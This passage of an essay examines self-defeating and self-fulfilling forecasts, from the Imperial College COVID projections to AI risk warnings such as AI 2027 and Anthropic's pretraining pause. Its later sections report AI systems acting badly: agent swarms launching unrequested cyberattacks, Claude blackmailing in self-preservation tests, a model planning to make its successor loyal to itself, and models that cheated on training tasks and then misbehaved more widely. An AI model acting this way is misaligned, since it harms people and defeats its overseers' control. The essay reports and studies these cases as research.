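- **Scientific advice.** The British government's scientific advisory group had been offering ministers a range of measures. Two days after first discussing the Imperial paper, it made a single recommendation, to close schools. A graph comparing the demand for critical care with the number of beds may have shown some members for the first time how large the gap was.
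- **Government policy.** Britain changed its strategy immediately after the report came out, and within days it had adopted almost all the recommended measures.
- **Individual behaviour.** People who saw the projections may have cut their contacts by more than the rules required. For example, someone allowed to meet one person at a time could see a different friend every night or always the same one. This route is more speculative, because people were also reacting to other news, such as the number of infections.

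The projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain assumed that nobody would do anything in response. The government and the public both did a great deal, so the much lower death toll does not show that the model was too pessimistic, as critics claimed. White reports in *How models change the world* that Ferguson said 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen". His remark is compatible with the projection being correct, because the team never expected people to do nothing.

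Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe the move away from the 510,000 scenario as a distinctive kind of counterperformativity, but add in a footnote that it did not make the model less accurate. The footnote describes the case better, because the figure was conditional, like the doctor's statement about exercise, and people's response left it as accurate as before.

The projections for particular policies are more vulnerable. The team specified what the government would do and assumed how far people would comply, but left out spontaneous changes in behaviour. If the published numbers made people more careful than the team had assumed, the report affected deaths other than through the named policies. A conditional forecast can undermine itself in this way, and the risk was real here because the model's results were especially sensitive to how well social distancing worked.

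The low death toll could not show that the report had worked, either. People in many places reduced their contacts before their governments told them to, and Britain might have changed course without the report. The virus might also have been less deadly than the team assumed. *Austinian model evaluation* (Van Basshuysen, 2023) makes a related point with an invented vaccination campaign. Modellers predict that payments will raise uptake to a target, the government pays, and uptake reaches the target. The prediction is accurate, but people might have got vaccinated anyway to protect their families. An accurate forecast therefore does not by itself show that using the model made a difference.

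Better evidence would come from testing the parts of the model separately. The 510,000 figure relied on an estimate that about 0.9% of infected people would die. Researchers can check that estimate even after a lockdown, because a lockdown mainly changes how many people catch the virus, not how deadly it is to those who do. They can also compare the projection for the adopted policy with what happened, although they still have to separate the policy's effect from other changes.

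Judging the report by the 510,000 figure may have done practical harm. In autumn 2020, Britain's scientific advisers called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the earlier projections, which people had heeded, may have made the government more reluctant to act on the new warning.

### Forecasting in order to change behaviour

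If a forecast can prevent harm, a scientist might choose what to publish in order to prevent it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues accept that people can count a model's good influence in its favour afterwards, but they oppose "wishful modelling", their term for building or choosing a model to produce that influence.

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, and Stephanie Harvard took a harder line in 2022, writing that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Measures such as lockdowns do harm as well as good, and reasonable people disagree about whether they are worth it. Scientists who publish an unlikely worst case to push the public towards lockdown make that choice for the public and distort the information people need to make it themselves. Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to provide conditional projections and leave the decision to the public and its representatives.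 Winsberg agrees that people should judge a model by whether it suits its purpose, so the dispute is about which purposes are acceptable.

In his 2023 paper, van Basshuysen replies that influence can be a legitimate purpose if scientists pursue it truthfully. Economists who design auctions, for example, openly use models to change how people trade. He also argues that a truthful model doesn't distort a government's weighing of costs and benefits, because the policy has had no effect yet when the government decides. A scientist may publish an accurate estimate of a disease's risk in the hope that more people will get vaccinated. Exaggerating the risk for the same reason would be wrong, even if it saved lives, because the scientist would be imposing her own values on the public.

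The two sides disagree less than the word "never" suggests, since both reject exaggeration and both allow accurate conditional forecasts. Where they still disagree, Van Basshuysen has the stronger argument. A doctor who accurately describes the dangers of smoking does nothing wrong by hoping that the patient will quit.

Ortmann identifies four ways in which forecasting to influence people could be wrong. Scientists may hide that they are trying to influence anyone, take over decisions that belong to politicians or other authorised people, misdescribe what they are forecasting, or impose a result that some of the people affected don't want. None of these applies to the doctor or the auction designers, who work openly and with permission.

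He finds the alternatives inadequate. Judging a forecast's influence only afterwards requires scientists to ignore effects they can foresee. Publishing only conditional forecasts does not always avoid the problem either. Suppose an economist correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. If the statement makes customers nervous, withdrawals by 5% might be enough, and the forecast will again have affected the outcome other than through the action it names.

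Ortmann's most controversial claim is that influencing people without their consent is sometimes justified. His example is a model of climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute, regardless of what the others do. If governments conclude from the model that cooperation is hopeless, they may stop trying to cooperate and so help make that conclusion true. Scientists who suspect this can keep using the model, say nothing, or switch to another model that the evidence supports equally well. Each option may affect the climate, and scientists cannot ask everyone for permission. Since they have to choose, Ortmann argues, at least one option must be justified.

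The example shows that scientists cannot always avoid influencing what they study. It does not justify telling people something false, because the alternative models fit the evidence as well as the original. Scientists could also explain openly that their choice of model may affect what governments do. Ortmann sets this option aside partly because he thinks it would be out of place in a summary for policymakers, but he does so too quickly.

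## Whether AI risk forecasts and warnings defeat themselves

Britain changed course within days of the Imperial College report. For a forecast of AI catastrophe to defeat itself, AI companies or governments would have to respond in a similar way. The argument that they will has four steps:

1. People who can reduce the risk believe the forecast.
2. They act because of it.
3. Their action makes a catastrophe less likely.
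4. The forecast therefore proves too pessimistic.

The last step fails if the forecast was self-consistent, because it then already allowed for the reaction.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert made a version of this argument in 2016 about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* later applied it to advanced AI. Both discuss self-defeating predictions without using the word "counterperformativity". MacKenzie developed the idea of counterperformativity for financial models, so applying it to AI forecasts extends it. This is most useful when a forecast has effects that don't depend on anyone believing it, for example because developers train an AI model on the text.

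### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, an error he called "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's prediction of a bloody revolution, which assumed that the ruling classes would not act to avert it, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many stored years as two digits.

Schubert gave two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Second, people slide between predictions and warnings, so "this will happen unless we act" turns into "this will happen". He suspected that forecasters sometimes prefer the plain prediction because it has more effect. People expect somebody to act, so they can easily dismiss a warning about what would happen if nobody did.

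Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months and wants developers to pause. A pause would make a takeover on that schedule less likely, so Christiano's statement makes more sense as a warning than as an unconditional forecast.

Schubert considered sleepwalk bias one reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, though other reasons might outweigh it. People who study such risks might also have corrected for the bias already, or even overcorrected. He did not claim that people always avert the disasters they foresee, and he thought it would be dangerous to relax because of his argument, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

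Readers offered counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change, where warnings did not prevent serious harm. They also questioned some of the supposed successes. Thomas Malthus, for instance, is famous for predicting that population would outgrow the food supply, but his claim was about what would happen if nothing checked population growth. These examples can't show how common the bias is, because either side can pick cases that suit it. Estimating that would require a representative sample of old predictions, which nobody in the exchange had.

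Schubert added that sleepwalking is less likely when people can see a disaster coming in time and are able to act. With AI, competition makes it difficult to act. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company may therefore fully believe a warning and still not act on it.

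### Estimates that assume different responses

Experts who have thought about AI risk for years still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that part of the gap comes from unstated assumptions about how companies and governments will respond.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Two experts agree that the risk is 30% without strict regulation and 5% with it. One thinks strict regulation is 80% likely, so her overall estimate is 10%. The other thinks it is 20% likely, so his is 25%. A colleague who shares their view of the technology but assumes, without saying so, that there will be no strict regulation would report 30%.

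The suggestion is plausible, but the essay gives no data on how much of the real gap it explains. Some disagreements also remain when the response is clear. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that very small risk would require many years of slowdown. He thinks it would probably also require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. Conditional forecasts would clarify their disagreement about how much a given amount of caution would achieve, but would not resolve it.

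### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Chinese spies steal one of the systems in February 2027, and over that year AI comes to surpass humans at every task. Everyone dies unless an oversight committee votes to slow down, in which case humanity flourishes and settles the solar system.

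The authors wanted the scenario to be accurate. In a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called it their "best guess" at the impact superhuman AI might have. They considered the part through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. In a footnote, they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events would not happen.

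Someone can predict an event and hope to be wrong without contradiction. But if readers share that hope and act on it, an accurate scenario has to include their actions. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with the AI researcher Saffron Huang, reports that Kokotajlo did not expect the scenario to have much influence. If he was right, its authors could safely ignore its effects, but it would also do little to prevent the ending they feared.

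Huang thinks he underrated his influence. She mainly objects that the smooth, detailed story and the authors' credentials make its events seem almost inevitable, when the authors could have pointed out where people might change them. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing and discouraging. Amodei is similarly concerned about fatalism in general. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

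One of the two endings of *AI 2027* is a success, which counts against reading the scenario as fatalistic. Huang's complaint is stronger as a point about usefulness, because the scenario gave readers little advice on how to bring about the better ending. Kokotajlo told her that recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. In July 2026 his group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040.

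### Whether the warnings changed anything

The three-part test for counterperformativity requires that a forecast or warning be used, that its use have an effect, and that the outcome end up further from the one described. Evidence of use is easy to find. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic cited a warning from inside the industry, a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. The company noted that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and promised to explain how it would contribute.

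It is harder to show that warnings caused anyone to slow down. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026, two developments had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

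These accounts suggest that events persuaded the companies more than published forecasts did. But Amodei still relied partly on a forecast to interpret the breach. The breach had hurt no one and caused little economic damage, so it was a weak reason to slow down unless one expected worse to follow. He was alarmed because he thought a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months if AI kept improving and remained as poorly controlled.

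On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

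This is the clearest case of a leading company slowing down because of future risk, but Amodei did not credit anyone else's forecast. What Anthropic would have done otherwise is also uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. The transfer of staff makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely.

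The delay itself probably postponed dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the postponement at a median of only 2–3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run is on hold.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing this while AI research became automated, full automation would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not an independent check. Even the 126-day delay they calculate for a 60-day wait is far shorter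 than the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

However, the length of a delay does not measure how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of security work could matter a lot if it prevented a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that Anthropic's earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies still did not seem to be using the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

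### Scoring progress and catastrophe separately

Nobody can yet check whether a forecast of catastrophe in 2027 or later was too pessimistic, but some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

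*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The slower progress is not clear evidence that the scenario defeated itself, because the 65% figure covers 2025, before OpenAI's pause or Anthropic's delay.

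Neither result shows whether warnings of catastrophe were right. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same rapid progress and differ in what people do about it, so we cannot infer which ending is more likely from accurate predictions of capability. Fast progress might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but that claim needs a separate argument.

A single forecast that combines the chance that dangerous AI will exist with the chance that it will cause a catastrophe can hide a warning's effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist by 2030, and a 40% chance that it will cause one if it exists. Her overall forecast is 20%. Progress then turns out faster than she expected, and such AI is certain to exist by 2030. Meanwhile, her warning leads to safeguards that halve the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%.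 The overall risk is still 20%, so her warning seems to have changed nothing, although the risk would have been 40% without it.

### Warnings that speed up AI development

People who hear a warning about AI also hear that AI will be powerful, and some may respond by trying to build it first or build it better. The best-documented example is the founding of Anthropic. Amodei joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but soon began to worry about the risks. He concluded that the size of the risks depended on developers' choices, so he helped found a company that would build AI carefully and press competitors to copy its safety practices.

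Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his own account, concern about AI risk helped create a company that speeds up AI. He believes the overall risk is still lower than it would be without Anthropic, but no one can observe that alternative. He describes his own reasoning rather than the influence of a particular forecast, so the case shows that worry about AI can lead people to build it, but not that a published warning did so.

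The evidence about governments is thinner. In an interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. One critic faults the scenario for centering on competition with China. But Vance's answer is weak evidence that the scenario sped anything up, because American officials had been preoccupied with that competition for years, and he did at least treat a pause as a possibility.

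### Training AI on text about dangerous AI

Forecasts might also help to fulfil themselves by becoming training data for AI models. If much of what a model reads about AI describes machines that deceive people and seek power, the model may be more likely to behave that way when asked to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It resembles Barnesian performativity more than Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody has to believe the text.

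*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by pretraining four versions of a fairly small, 6.9-billion-parameter language model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

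The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. A passage in *AI 2027*, in which an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself, inspired one of the questions. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other questions, drawn from textbooks, tested whether the effects would carry over to situations the documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

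| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose misaligned actions less often, which supports the hypothesis. But the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines along with any forecasts, so the result does not show how much forecasts contributed. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a modest effect on the questions they covered and none on the others.

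Companies also train models further before releasing them. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose misaligned actions much less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9% of the time compared with 34%, when both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest). The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, contrary to what the hypothesis would suggest. Examples of misaligned AI did cause a lasting increase in misalignment in some versions that received them only late in pretraining.

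The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points. The models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting over many steps in the real world. The later training left out some methods that leading companies use, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The experiment therefore shows that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions, but not that warnings have made any deployed system dangerous.

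Anthropic suspects that something similar happened to its own models. Euronews (2026) reports that the company traced blackmail by Claude in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. Silicon Canals first presented this as a proven cause, then corrected it to the researchers' preferred hypothesis. Later models did not blackmail anyone in the test, but they may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining.

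An experiment by other Anthropic researchers offers more direct support. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad eliminated the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues tested whether their stories of well-behaved AI could prevent a similar spread of bad behaviour, but found no such benefit.

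If warnings do affect AI models in this way, one remedy is to add stories of aligned AI to the training text. In these tests, adding such stories reduced misaligned choices much more than removing discussion of AI did. Many of the stories described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so the models still learned about the danger.
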